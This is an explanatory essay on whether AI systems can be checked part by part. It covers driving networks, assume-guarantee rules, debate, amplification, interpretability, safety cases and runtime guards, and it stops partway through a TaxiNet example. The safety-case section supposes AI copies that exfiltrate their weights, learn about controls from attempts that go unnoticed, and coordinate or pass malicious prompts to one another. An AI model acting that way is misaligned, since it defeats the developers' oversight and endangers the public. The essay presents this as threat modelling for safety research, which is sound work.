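# Checking AI systems part by part: the decomposability assumption in alignment methods

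## What it takes to check a system part by part

Engineers usually check a complicated machine by dividing it into parts, checking each part separately and combining the results into a verdict on the whole. Most methods for showing that an AI system is safe work the same way, though they may divide a network, a task, a range of tests or an argument. These methods all rely on a decomposability assumption, which is that the thing being checked can be divided into parts whose separate checks support a conclusion about the whole. Conventional machines usually meet this assumption because they are designed to, but a neural network that learned its job from examples may not. Researchers disagree about how much this matters and what to do about it.

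Some self-driving cars are built from separate modules, and others use an end-to-end design. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe the older, modular design as a pipeline. A perception module finds objects and drivable road in the sensor data. A planning module chooses a trajectory, using forecasts of where other road users will go. A control module turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can debug, improve or replace one module without changing the others.

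The newer design replaces the modules with a single network. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes an early version that the chipmaker NVIDIA tested on the road. The network took images from one forward-facing camera and output a single number, the steering command. The team trained it on about 72 hours of recorded human driving. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another. The team did not assign any part of the network to find lane markings or plan a path. An inspector can check whether the modular car detects cyclists at dusk by testing a module, but it is not clear where to look in the single network, because its only output is a steering command.

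### Three conditions

Checking a system part by part requires three things. The checker has to be able to identify the parts, which means saying where each one ends and what it is for. A check made on a part alone has to stay valid once the part is in the system. The checker also needs a composition rule, which is a valid way to draw a conclusion about the whole from results about the parts.

The modular car is built from identifiable parts, but that alone guarantees very little. In *Composition for Component-Based Modeling*, Gössler and Sifakis (2005) distinguish composability, where a part keeps its property after assembly, from compositionality, where properties of the parts yield a property of the whole. One of their concerns is deadlock, a state in which a program can do nothing further. Two programs that never deadlock alone can deadlock together if one keeps offering an exchange that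 the other is never ready to accept. They thought engineers understood such failures poorly and gave interacting features in telecommunications as an example.

Something similar can happen in a self-driving car. Suppose engineers test the perception module on footage from human drivers and it does well. Then the planning module steers the car a little wide on a bend, and the camera records a view unlike any in that footage. The test result was accurate for the human footage, but it no longer applies. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in driving policies that learned by imitation. A small deviation leads to unfamiliar situations, and the errors compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. Bojarski and colleagues had anticipated this and added artificially shifted and rotated images to their training data so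 that the network would learn to recover.

A check on one component may no longer hold when the component is reused in a different system. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket crashed about 40 seconds after take-off, at a cost of around half a billion dollars. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, trace the loss to a software module that the engineers had reused from Ariane 4. An earlier analysis had correctly shown that a certain value in the module could never grow too large on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory. The limit appeared in an obscure part of a document and nowhere in the code, and the engineers had tested the guidance unit and the flight software separately.

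Jézéquel and Meyer wanted every reusable part to carry a contract stating what the part may assume about its surroundings and what it then guarantees. They thought a contract would probably have prevented the crash, though they granted that such judgements are risky after the fact. Meyer's company promoted the method, so he was hardly a neutral judge. But their diagnosis, that the part was sound only under a condition nobody rechecked, does not depend on whether contracts are the right remedy.

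### How much interaction is too much

Even in a well-divided system, the parts interact somewhat. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) worked out when one can ignore these interactions. His example is a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. Good but imperfect walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, which start at different temperatures. After several hours, each room has settled at its own temperature, but the rooms still differ from one another. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

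For cubicles of equal size, the temperature Tᵢ of cubicle i changes at the rate

dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

where rᵢⱼ measures how readily heat passes between cubicles i and j. Write the coefficients in a square table, with cubicles from the same room next to each other, and the large ones fall into blocks along the diagonal. Everything outside the blocks is zero or below some small number ε. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable: its parts interact strongly inside themselves and weakly, but not negligibly, with each other. In the short run each part then behaves almost independently of the rest. In the long run it depends on the rest only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the building.

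A tester can ignore the other parts of a system only if the result doesn't have to hold beyond the short run. For example, a test of one room can ignore the neighbouring rooms if its result has to hold for an hour, but if it has to hold for a week, the test needs to include the neighbours' temperatures, though only their averages. How long the short run lasts depends on ε. In a building, one can work out ε from the walls, but a trained network doesn't come with a table of the values needed, so somebody would have to measure them.

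Simon conceded that "vanishingly few" of all conceivable systems have this property, but he argued that it is common in nature. His example is two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 pieces and are often interrupted by telephone calls. One builds stable subassemblies of about ten pieces. The other builds each watch in one go, and it falls apart at every interruption. With a 0.01 probability of interruption per piece, the second watchmaker needs about four thousand times as long per watch. Systems made of stable subassemblies are therefore the ones that have had time to evolve.

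It is a good argument about things that come into being by assembly. End-to-end training does not assemble a network from finished subassemblies; it adjusts the whole thing at once. So the watchmakers give no direct reason to expect near-decomposability there, though some other pressure might produce it. Simon also left open a less comfortable possibility, that people find the world hierarchic partly because whatever is complex without being hierarchic escapes their understanding. (A later commentary, *Simon on complexity* (2013), judges his account of social complexity significantly incomplete, since he never took up the theory of complex adaptive systems.)

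### The assume-guarantee rule

Contracts make a composition rule possible. In its simplest form the rule runs: part A guarantees p; part B, assuming p, guarantees q; so the pair guarantees q. Let A be the perception module and p the property that it reports every pedestrian within 60 metres. Let B be the planning module and q the property that the car never chooses a path through a pedestrian. One team checks that perception delivers p. Another checks that the planning module achieves q whenever it receives p. Nobody has to examine the two together. In the notation of computer science:

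```
⟨true⟩  A       ⟨p⟩
⟨p⟩     B       ⟨q⟩
-------------------
⟨true⟩  A ‖ B   ⟨q⟩
```

Here ⟨x⟩ M ⟨y⟩ means that any system that contains M and satisfies x also satisfies y. The word "true" stands for no assumption, and A ‖ B means A and B running together.

Contracts reduce the number of things to check. Twenty parts with contracts need 20 checks, plus a comparison of each assumption with the guarantee meant to satisfy it. Without contracts, a problem could arise from any of the 190 pairs or from some larger group, and 20 parts have 2²⁰ combinations, which is over a million. The parts' internal states also multiply, so 20 parts with only ten states each can have 10²⁰ states between them. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) call this "state explosion" the main limit on model checking, the automatic search through everything a system can do.

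Separate checks can find faults that a check of the whole would miss. Blundell, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2005), in *Assume-Guarantee Testing*, applied the rule to the control software of a NASA planetary rover and found that one component did not match its design. The mismatch did not break the property under test, so the assembled system would have passed a check for that property. The researchers also note that it is often difficult to find a p that is simpler than a full description of A but strong enough for B to work with, and that scaling the formal version of the method up to industrial systems is hard even for experts.

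The rule also fails if the assumptions are circular. *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) gives a small example. One program waits until y equals 1 and then sets x to 1, while the other waits until x equals 1 and then sets y to 1. Each program keeps its contract if the other does, but if x and y both start at zero, both programs wait forever.

Real systems contain circular dependencies, so forbidding circular reasoning doesn't solve the problem. A perception module may detect pedestrians reliably only below a certain speed, while the planning module keeps the speed down only if the perception module reports pedestrians. Rushby checked by machine a rule that handles this by reasoning over time. If each part's property has held up to now, the other's must hold at the next step, so neither can be the first to fail. The problem is still unresolved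 for cars. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that circular reasoning is where current modular assurance will probably reach its limits, and treats the modular method as a basis for extension.

Real parts, especially learned ones, meet their guarantees only most of the time, but a weaker form of the rule still holds. If p fails on at most a fraction a of drives, and the planning module violates q on at most a fraction b of the drives where p holds, then q fails on at most a + b of all drives, whether or not the two kinds of failure tend to coincide. By the same reasoning, a chain of twenty parts that each fail once in a thousand drives fails at most once in fifty. But a has to be the failure rate with this planning module driving the car, on the roads where the car will actually go. A rate measured on someone else's footage is not a substitute, so the bound is only as reliable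 as the claim that the check still holds once the parts are assembled.

### What end-to-end training leaves out

During training, the camera-to-steering network receives an image and produces a steering command. A program compares that command with what the human driver did. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates which small change to each of the network's roughly 250,000 adjustable numbers would reduce the error, and changes them all. This repeats over a great many images. Steering error is the only training target, so nothing rewards a clear boundary between detecting the road and deciding how to steer. The result is a monolithic learned policy, meaning one trained network that maps inputs to actions, with no internal parts that its designers specified.

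Something like perception can still arise inside a network trained end to end. When Bojarski and colleagues looked at the early layers of theirs, the activity clearly traced the outline of an unpaved road, though they had never labelled road outlines. They had intended the early layers to extract features and the later ones to act as a controller, but they said that end-to-end training rules out any "clean break" between the two. So a network may have parts that nobody has specified. A contract between those parts requires someone to write down what the early layers deliver to the later ones and under what conditions. Training produces no such statement, and the later layers adapt to whatever the early layers supply, including mistakes.

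ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, treats software as a hierarchy of components with a full specification for each. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, concluded that in an end-to-end network the separate unit "no longer exists". Even if someone extracts a structure from the trained network, they argued, retraining on slightly different data can change it arbitrarily. They inferred this from how training works and did not measure it, so retrained networks may end up with much the same structure every time. They advised that the standard not encourage end-to-end designs, but the industry moved toward them. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's 2024 driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network.

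The modular car shares some of these difficulties, since its perception module is usually learned too. Salay and colleagues ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Rules capture only part of the category, and examples have to supply the rest. One can write down that a pedestrian is under nine feet tall and use this to throw out false detections, but a list of such facts falls far short of a complete specification, even though the module's boundary is clear. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) raises a further problem at the level of the whole car. It objects that ISO/PAS 8800, newer guidance on AI in vehicles, assumes someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole car into numerical targets for the AI component. Nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions with a driver on standby.

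Engineers at Google described a more everyday form of the problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). If a model uses input signals x₁ to xₙ, a change in the distribution of x₁ may change the weight the model gives to each of the other signals. The same is true of changes to training settings, data selection and nearly everything else one might adjust. They call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

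A part can pass a stricter test than before while the system as a whole gets worse. If one signal was slightly wrong, the model downstream has probably adapted to the error, and correcting the signal then hurts the system's performance. Where several models vote, improving one can lower the group's accuracy if its remaining mistakes now coincide more often with those of the others. These observations come from people who ran large systems and report no experiment. They also mostly concern changes to a system. If a finished network's weights stay fixed, the results of checking it still apply to that version. CACE undermines the assumption that they also apply to the next version.

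The narrow interface that makes it possible to check modules separately also reduces performance. Guan and colleagues point out that perception modules are often optimised for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that the summaries passed between modules discard information from the sensors. Many recent systems therefore keep recognisable stages, such as a map of the scene from above, but train them together end to end to improve the final plan. It is still an open question whether a good score on one of these stages implies anything about the car's driving.

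It may be better to measure decomposability in each network. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into categories. A network passes if several components can replace it. Together, the components must agree with the original on nearly all inputs close to the boundary between categories, where a small change flips the answer. Each component must also be smaller than the original and sufficiently different from the others. Language models largely passed, but vision models often failed. Passing is less useful than an engineer of the modular car would like, because the components handle different categories rather than successive stages of work such as perception and planning.

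### Four methods, four things to split

The discussion so far has been about dividing a machine into parts, but only one of the four main methods for assuring AI systems does this.

| Method | What it is | What it splits | A piece, in the driving case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | An argument | The claim that the car stops for pedestrians at night |
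| Interpretability | The study of a trained network's insides to find out how it produces its outputs | A mechanism | The units that respond to the edge of the road |
| Scalable oversight | Methods that help weaker judges supervise AI work they could not assess unaided | A task | One step in a long review of the car's software |
| Evaluation | Tests of what a system does in chosen situations | A range of behaviour | Merging onto a motorway in rain |

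A safety argument can be divided into parts even when the system it covers cannot. For a car that uses a single network to turn camera images into steering, the argument can branch into claims about the camera, the brakes, the permitted roads and the network, while the network itself remains undivided. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) sets out a safety argument for vehicles that contain a large language model, working down from a single top-level claim placed within the vehicle's architecture. Carmakers who install such a model generally cannot inspect its internals, but they can still lay out such an argument. They can also treat the model as a sealed component and enforce a contract on it from outside.

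A network with separable parts can also produce work that is hard to check in parts. Researchers might find separate mechanisms in a network that writes software for a self-driving car, yet a human reviewer might be unable to check that software section by section, because the dangerous error lies in how two distant sections fit together and each looks fine alone. Testers can easily divide driving situations into rain, darkness and roadworks, whatever the network is like inside, but good results in rain and in darkness do not establish how the car will perform on a wet night. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) appeals to evidence that involves no division, the company's driving record, since each mile on the road tests every part of the car at once.

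## The view that parts can be found or built

Waymo could compile a driving record because it is easy to tell when a car has crashed. Many of the jobs people want to give AI systems are harder to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can take in enough of such a job to tell how well an AI system is doing it, and the results may take years to arrive. Some researchers conclude that people will have to check such work, and the systems that do it, in parts. They think this is feasible because usable parts already exist or because people can build them.

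### One path through a million claims

Suppose an AI system reports that a car's control software is safe. The report depends on ten subclaims, each of those depends on ten more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level has a million claims, each simple enough for a person to check. At a minute each, checking them all would take about eight years of full-time work.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to avoid nearly all of that work. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains by exposing the other's errors. In the software example, Alice lists her ten subclaims and Bob picks the one he thinks is false. Alice then lists the ten claims that support it, and Bob picks again. After six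 picks they reach a single claim at the bottom, and the judge checks that one.

If Alice and Bob both play well, checking one claim in a million can settle whether the report is true, because Bob chooses the claim. A claim drawn at random would be useless. Suppose each claim follows from the ten below it. If the report is false, at least one of its subclaims is false, at least one of the claims below that is false, and so on, so Bob always has a false claim to pick. If the report is true and Alice supports it honestly, every path down the tree ends in a true claim and Bob loses.

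Irving and colleagues show how this works for counting prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below x and how many below x/2. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the two halves is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. For x up to about a billion, thirty halvings leave a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Until then, the judge only has to add and subtract.

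They also proved that debate can, in principle, solve any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. It includes counting exponentially many objects and working out perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves. For each problem in PSPACE, there is a judge for which the best play on both sides produces the right answer. The judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps it takes also grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

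The proof is short, because every PSPACE question q has an equivalent of the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

The answer to q is yes exactly when Alice can win the debate, meaning that she has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on, until the judge H accepts. The theorem guarantees that a suitable judge exists for each problem, but not that a human is one. It also assumes perfect play by agents with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues treat the result as an analogy.

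Later papers have relaxed some of these assumptions and given tighter estimates of the effort oversight requires. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a guarantee for debaters with limited computing time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. In their method, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. For a computation of a million operations, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn where Bob is pointing and three more to check that operation. They proved that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This is about as little reading as oversight could require, but the method depends on every operation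 having a fixed rule that the judge can apply without looking at anything else.

Irving and colleagues do not explicitly claim that every human dispute breaks down into points a person can check, and they worry about arguments built on concepts the judge does not understand. They are more explicit about the composition rule. One debater can summarise several lines of evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They write that this works perfectly if the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but they are unsure that it works in general. They also say that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can establish. One known difficulty is the obfuscated argument, in which a liar spreads an error through an argument so large that the opponent cannot locate it.

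A claim also has to keep the same meaning from one step of the debate to the next. Irving and colleagues tested this with pictures of handwritten digits. Two search programs had access to the whole picture and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to the judge, a small neural network. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, the honest program won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest program had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% of the time if it did not. Without that commitment, the dishonest program can fit its false answer to the pixels its opponent has already revealed.

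### Building answers from subquestions

Debate starts with a finished answer and works down. Irving and colleagues came upon it while studying iterated amplification, the method of Christiano and colleagues, which works upward from subquestions. Suppose a person has to choose between two designs for a city's public transport. The person asks an AI model, X, which design would be more useful, which would cost more and what could go wrong with each. The person then weighs the answers, which involves value judgements as well as facts. Training consists of four processes that run at the same time:

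1. A person receives a question, puts several subquestions to X, and uses X's replies to write an answer. The system records each of the person's decisions.
2. A second model learns to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines the replies.
3. This imitator works with X to answer many more questions than the person has time for.
4. X learns to produce those answers directly, without the subquestions.

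At first X answers at random, so the person can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to answer those, and the person can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions. X learns to answer those too, and the process repeats. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the answers that an exponentially large team of copies of the person would give.

Christiano and colleagues say their key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy alone. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from them. Christiano and colleagues also point out that human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests. This is evidence that dividing a task improves the answer, but a safety check needs the answer to be right, and a company that does better than any of its employees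 can still be badly mistaken.

They tested the method on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points joined by 128 one-way links. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, and only modestly more training steps. Because a hand-written program split the questions, the researchers say the experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks. Accuracy also fell slightly with each extra level of subquestions, because each answer depends on several correct answers from the level below. The researchers' proposal assumes that if an answer to a subquestion is correct by itself, it is also correct for the purpose of the larger question.

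X does not have to answer a question by working through its subquestions. Christiano and colleagues expect that it will often solve problems in other ways, including by methods that "treat the problem holistically". They count this as an advantage, since solving the pieces separately can be very inefficient. Amplification can therefore produce a monolithic network, even though it requires tasks that can be split into parts.

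### Why a network might have parts

People would still have to trust that finished network on questions nobody had split up for it. Mechanistic interpretability is another way to check the network. Researchers study its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to work out how it computes its outputs. Goodfire, a company that does this research, describes the work as breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and then testing those hypotheses.

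The case for starting with parts is again about the amount of work involved. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) begins with the number of possible inputs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible 100-by-100 images even in pure black and white, so nobody can understand a vision network by trying them all. Programmers have the same difficulty with ordinary software and get round it by reading the code. A network's parameters, like a program's code, are a finite description of what it does with every input.

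A reader can't understand a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Someone reverse engineering a program has to divide its memory into variables and work out the meaning of each. Olah argues that interpretability researchers must likewise divide a network's internal activity into features, which are pieces they can understand independently. He thinks reverse engineering a network would be impossible otherwise.

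Olah explains why people need parts, but a network might not have any. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a Goodfire study, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) "take for granted" that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not equally. Without this kind of modularity, they write, networks "couldn't be decomposed into separable functional units".

Proponents of this view have some grounds for expecting trained networks to have separable parts. Each layer of a network multiplies the activity it receives by a set of weights. If an input produces none of the activity that certain weights respond to, the product is zero and those weights don't affect the output. Many artificial neurons also output zero unless their input crosses a threshold. In a driving network, the weights that respond to roundabouts might therefore do nothing on a straight motorway.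 Training could also favour modularity. When a task consists of nearly independent smaller tasks, it may be easier to train a mechanism for each than to adjust everything together. If this hypothesis is correct, it gives a reason to expect near-decomposability in trained networks, which Simon's parable of the watchmakers does not.

A network that uses few of its weights at a time may still not divide into parts, since each input could use a different, overlapping selection. Researchers can also easily invent parts that the network does not have. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a separate component for every training example, which reproduces the network's output on that example and stays switched off for all the others. Together, these components would match the network perfectly on the training data, but they would only be a lookup table and would reveal nothing about how the network works.

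To exclude such cases, the researchers add a requirement. For any given input, it must be possible to remove the components that the input does not need, in any combination and wholly or partly, without much effect on the output. Let S₁ be the components needed for input x₁ and S₂ those needed for input x₂, and write f(x | S) for the output on x when only the components in S are present. The requirement then implies that

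f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

where S₁ ∪ S₂ means both sets together. Adding the components for one input does not disturb the explanation of the other, so researchers can in principle join explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole network. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore assume that parts exist, but they state the other two conditions precisely and train their components to meet them. A complete account of this kind would describe what the network computes, and somebody would still have to judge whether that was safe.

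### Dividing a deployment

Safety engineers can start without any account of the network's insides. Six industries in Britain use safety cases, and Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the practice to advanced AI. They modelled their framework on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each component could fail and what would follow. They divide the deployment, which includes all the running copies of the AI models, the ordinary software around them and the people who supervise them. The framework has six steps:

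1. The developers describe the deployment and the decision they want approved, such as giving 1,000 test users access through a chat window.
2. They replace the general claim that the deployment will not cause a catastrophe with a list of specific outcomes to rule out. One such outcome is that a model copies its own weights to an outside server.
3. They justify assumptions that do not depend on how the AI behaves, for example that outsiders cannot steal the weights without its help.
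4. They divide the deployment into subsystems. A subsystem might be one copy of a model together with a second model that monitors its outputs.
5. They estimate the risk that a subsystem causes one of the listed outcomes by itself.
6. They estimate the risk that several subsystems cause one together.

In the fifth step, developers can argue that a subsystem is incapable of causing the outcome, that control measures would stop it from doing so, or that it reliably behaves well. They may eventually also cite the judgement of trustworthy AI advisers. Clymer and colleagues give sixteen examples of such arguments and rate none of them highly on all three of their criteria: practicality, strength and suitability for very powerful systems.

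The risks of the subsystems do not combine in the obvious way. If each of n copies had the same independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a million copies and a p of one in a million, that is about 63%. Clymer and colleagues reject this formula, partly because developers would react to failed attempts. Suppose the developers would shut down every copy as soon as they caught one trying. A catastrophe then requires an attempt to succeed before they catch any, and once attempts begin, the probability of this is

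P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, the developers catch 49%, and the other 50% fail unnoticed. The risk is then 2%, no matter how many copies are running. This assumes that one attempt does not affect the next. Clymer and colleagues point out that a system could learn about the controls from an attempt that failed unnoticed, so they suggest letting AI systems practise in tests before measuring how often they succeed.

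The calculation also assumes that attempts come one at a time. If many copies act at once, the developers have no time to respond to the first failure. Copies could also pool their knowledge to design a weapon that none could design alone, or pass a malicious prompt to one another. The sixth step is meant to cover these dangers. Developers might monitor messages between copies, or measure how the quality of weapons research changes as a group grows from 10 copies to 100 to 1,000. Clymer and colleagues admit that their arguments are much easier to apply to one subsystem than to a large collection. This limitation is serious because copies of the same model share weights and therefore faults.

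All three conditions for checking by parts appear openly in the framework. Developers define the parts in the fourth step and ask in the sixth what changes when the parts operate together. To combine the results, they can use standard rules of probability, such as

P(A and B) = P(A | B) P(B)

where P(A | B) is the probability that claim A holds if claim B does. The rule is always valid, but P(A | B) describes how two claims depend on each other, and testing each claim separately does not reveal it.

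### What would count against the view

Irving and colleagues say it would count against debate if liars regularly beat honest debaters in front of human judges, or if each new statement still swung the judge's opinion at the end of a debate. They would accept debaters admitting that a question is too hard, unless this happened so often that debate became useless. Amplification would fail if a person with several copies of a model could do no better than one copy, since the model would then have nothing more to learn.

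It is harder to say what would refute the claim that networks have parts. Bushnaq and colleagues' assumption would be false if nearly every component of a network mattered on every input. That finding would undermine Olah's view less, because he thinks modularity only makes reverse engineering easier. But a search for parts might fail because the search method is flawed. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, removing certain combinations of supposedly unneeded components changes the output drastically, and they suspect that a better method would reduce the problem.

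Supporters of this view are also unsure how strict to be when they test a division into parts by removing the components it treats as unneeded. Each of these components can add a little noise, which normally cancels out. Removing only those that push the output one way can change it a great deal, even if the division is basically right. A fairer test would apply the same method for finding parts to a network of similar size whose parts are already known. If the method found those parts but found none in an ordinary trained network, that would be good evidence that the ordinary network had none. Supporters could then turn to designs that build separable parts into a network from the start.

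Clymer and colleagues expect their approach to change as AI systems become more powerful. Eventually the systems and their surroundings may become too complex for people to assess, and developers would have to rely on AI advisers to evaluate the safety of other AI systems.

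## The view that the model should be treated as untrusted and checked from outside

Engineers can also try to make a system safe without judging the AI model inside it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call this the "safe use of AI" and contrast it with "safe AI", the effort to make the model itself trustworthy. Under safe use, engineers treat the model as one opaque, untrusted component and design the rest of the system so that the model's mistakes do no harm. They still need to separate the model from the rest of the system, but they don't need to divide the model itself into parts.

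### Eight steps, and where they fail

Bloomfield and Rushby come from the engineering of critical systems such as aircraft flight control. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), they reduce the traditional process to eight steps. For an autopilot, the steps are roughly these:

1. Engineers describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the crew and the ways sensors fail.
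2. They write requirements for the effect the autopilot must have on that environment, such as keeping the aircraft within a range of altitudes.
3. They look for hazards, such as the nose pitching down when nobody has commanded it.
4. They write safety requirements, which set tolerable failure rates and may demand that no single fault can cause a catastrophe.
5. They check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard.
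6. They specify how the autopilot will work.
7. They verify that the specification and the finished autopilot meet the safety requirements, either in advance or with checks that run during flight.
8. They write a safety case arguing that all this is enough.

Steps 6 and 7 are difficult for any system that relies on machine learning, because nobody knows in enough detail how the learned part works. General-purpose models, which other companies adapt to many uses, make steps 1 to 5 difficult as well. Their developers don't know where the models will be used, so only the people who build a particular application can describe its environment and hazards.

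Problems in the early steps may matter more. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure in step 7, and investigators have traced all the failures to step 5 and the steps that feed into it. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight software, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

Testing can't replace the missing understanding. If a system runs for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. Airliners must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, calculate that testing alone would take about 115,000 years to show this. If engineers already understand how a system works well enough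 to be 95% confident that it has no dangerous faults, n hours without failure make another 10n likely.

This is the background to their claim that aligning opaque models is "an intractable problem". They argue that further training suppresses a language model's harmful outputs only imperfectly, because the model has a huge number of rare defects. That is a good reason to doubt that training alone could make a model as reliable as an airliner, but it doesn't show that alignment is impossible, and the two-page position paper that makes the claim contains no proof. The claim also depends on models staying opaque. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged that researchers had begun to link groups of artificial neurons to concepts, but they thought this was still some way from the understanding that assurance requires.

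### How a guard works

Their proposal relies on Step 7, which allows checks while the system is running. A guard is a separate mechanism that checks or limits a model's outputs during use. Engineers first define a region of safe operation, which can be much simpler than the system. For instance, operators can keep a nuclear reactor safe by watching a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without a detailed model of the core.

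Suppose x is the current state of the system, a is the action the model proposes and f(x, a) is the state that would result. The guard allows the action only if

f(x, a) ∈ R

where R is the set of states from which a simple fallback can still keep the system safe. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not hit anything, but it is already outside R because its brakes can't stop it in time. If the system starts inside R and the guard blocks every action that would take it outside, the fallback can always take over successfully, whatever the model proposes.

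Engineers call one common arrangement of this kind the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a high-performance learned controller that runs the system while a monitor watches. The monitor can reject or modify a single action, or hand control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. The simpler controller may do no more than brake or hover.

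A guard works best when it needs no AI. If a drone is safe as long as it stays within a block of airspace, conventional navigation and guidance systems can locate it and turn it back. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track, so that it doesn't have to recognise other traffic.

On an ordinary road, the guard has to locate pedestrians, which is hard to do without AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to other to bicycle to unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software would have had the same problem.

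An emergency brake with its own simple sensor avoids this dependence, but it covers only some hazards and may stop the car abruptly and needlessly. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions and not at all with sideways collisions at intersections. They therefore recommend several layers, as in a nuclear plant, where a second system is meant to keep the reactor within limits and a third shuts it down if the second fails.

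In a car, the main system might identify a cardboard box and plan to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect only an obstruction and stop hard. A middle system with its own AI perception could change lanes before the brake has to act. This would make emergency braking rarer, but the assurance would still come mainly from the brake, because the two AI systems may fail on the same occasions.

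A guard that blocks everything is perfectly safe and useless. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, expresses the two demands as

L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max

where L_system is the set of things the system can do, L_min the set it must be able to do and L_max the set it may do. A guard enforces only the right-hand side. Engineers have to establish the left-hand side some other way.

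### An aircraft on a taxiway

TaxiNet shows how much engineers can verify about a system without understanding the network inside it. TaxiNet is the perception network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. It takes a camera image and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. Pasareanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* gives two safety requirements: the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, and its heading within 35 degrees of the centreline's direction.

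The camera, the network and the changing light are too complicated for a formal check of the whole loop. The team replaced all three with a table of probabilities and kept the controller and the aircraft's motion as they were. They proceeded as follows:

1. They divided the distance from the centreline into three bands, with boundaries 2.7 metres to either side, and the heading into three bands, with boundaries at just under 12 degrees. Anything beyond the safety limits counts as an error.
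2. They ran the network on 11,108 images for which they knew the aircraft's true position, and counted how often the network reported each band when the truth was a given band.
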